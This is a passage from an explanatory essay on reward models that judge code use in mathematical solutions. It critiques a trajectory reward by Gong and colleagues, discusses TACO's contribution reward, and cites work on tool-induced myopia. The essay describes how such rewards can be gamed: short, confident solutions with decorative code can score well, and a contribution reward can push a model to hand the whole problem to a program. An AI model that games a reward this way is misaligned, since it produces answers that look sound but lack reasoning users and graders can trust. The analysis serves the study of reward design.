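Gong and colleagues' definition of a poor solution determined which examples the reward model learned from. They counted any solution with a wrong answer as poor and graded the rest on length, repetition and confidence. A solution got no marks for confidence if it contained words such as "maybe" or "recheck". None of these criteria measures whether the code contributed. A short, confident solution that ends with `print(401)` could score well, while one in which the model used a program to catch its own mistake could lose marks for its extra length and expressions of doubt. The reward model may not reproduce these rules exactly.

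The average score on four tests was 34.95 with the trajectory reward and 28.97 without it. Most of that gain comes from the 2024 AIME, where the number of problems solved rose from one to seven out of 30 (3.33% to 23.33%). On GSM8K the gain was only 1.1 points. The version without the reward has the same four scores as a separate baseline that did not use repaired solutions, so Gong and colleagues may have removed more than the reward. The experiment is weak evidence that the reward model improves mathematical performance, and it doesn't show whether the code became more useful.

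### Code that contributes but replaces the reasoning

Even a perfect measure of contribution would leave a more basic objection. A program can determine the answer while the solution explains nothing.

The largest whole number that cannot be made by adding 6s, 9s and 20s is 43. A short loop over the numbers up to 1,000 finds this answer but does not prove that every larger number can be made. The proof is that each number from 44 to 49 can be made, and adding 6s to these gives every larger number. If the model's forced answer before the call was a wrong guess, TACO would give the program the full +2 whether or not the solution included that argument.

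Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, call this problem tool-induced myopia. They tested models on PYMATH, a set of 1,679 competition-level problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient. Access to a code interpreter raised final-answer accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points but made the reasoning less coherent. The decline in reasoning was greater in models that called the interpreter more often. Mistakes also shifted from arithmetic towards faulty logic and unjustified assumptions.

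This is a different failure from decorative code, and a reward for contribution could make it worse. The model gets such a reward only if it does not yet have the right answer when the program runs, which encourages it to hand the whole problem to the program. The solution that gives a complete argument for 401 and then confirms it with a loop gets no reward for the loop, although many readers would prefer that solution.

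How much this matters depends on the purpose of the solution. In a competition that marks only the final number, it doesn't matter if the program did all the work. But a student who wants to know why the overlap must be subtracted twice learns little from the counting loop, and a mathematician cannot accept a search up to 1,000 as a proof about all numbers.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues address this loss of coherence with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of solutions to produce the better kind. They train the model to treat a program's output as evidence for an argument instead of a substitute for one. This improved both the accuracy of the answers and the depth of the reasoning, so using code does not have to make reasoning less coherent.

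That is a good reply to the objection, but a measure of contribution is still needed. A solution can contain a complete argument and still end with `print(401)`. Unless the preferred examples exclude such programs, preference training could teach a model to explain its answer well while still writing useless code.
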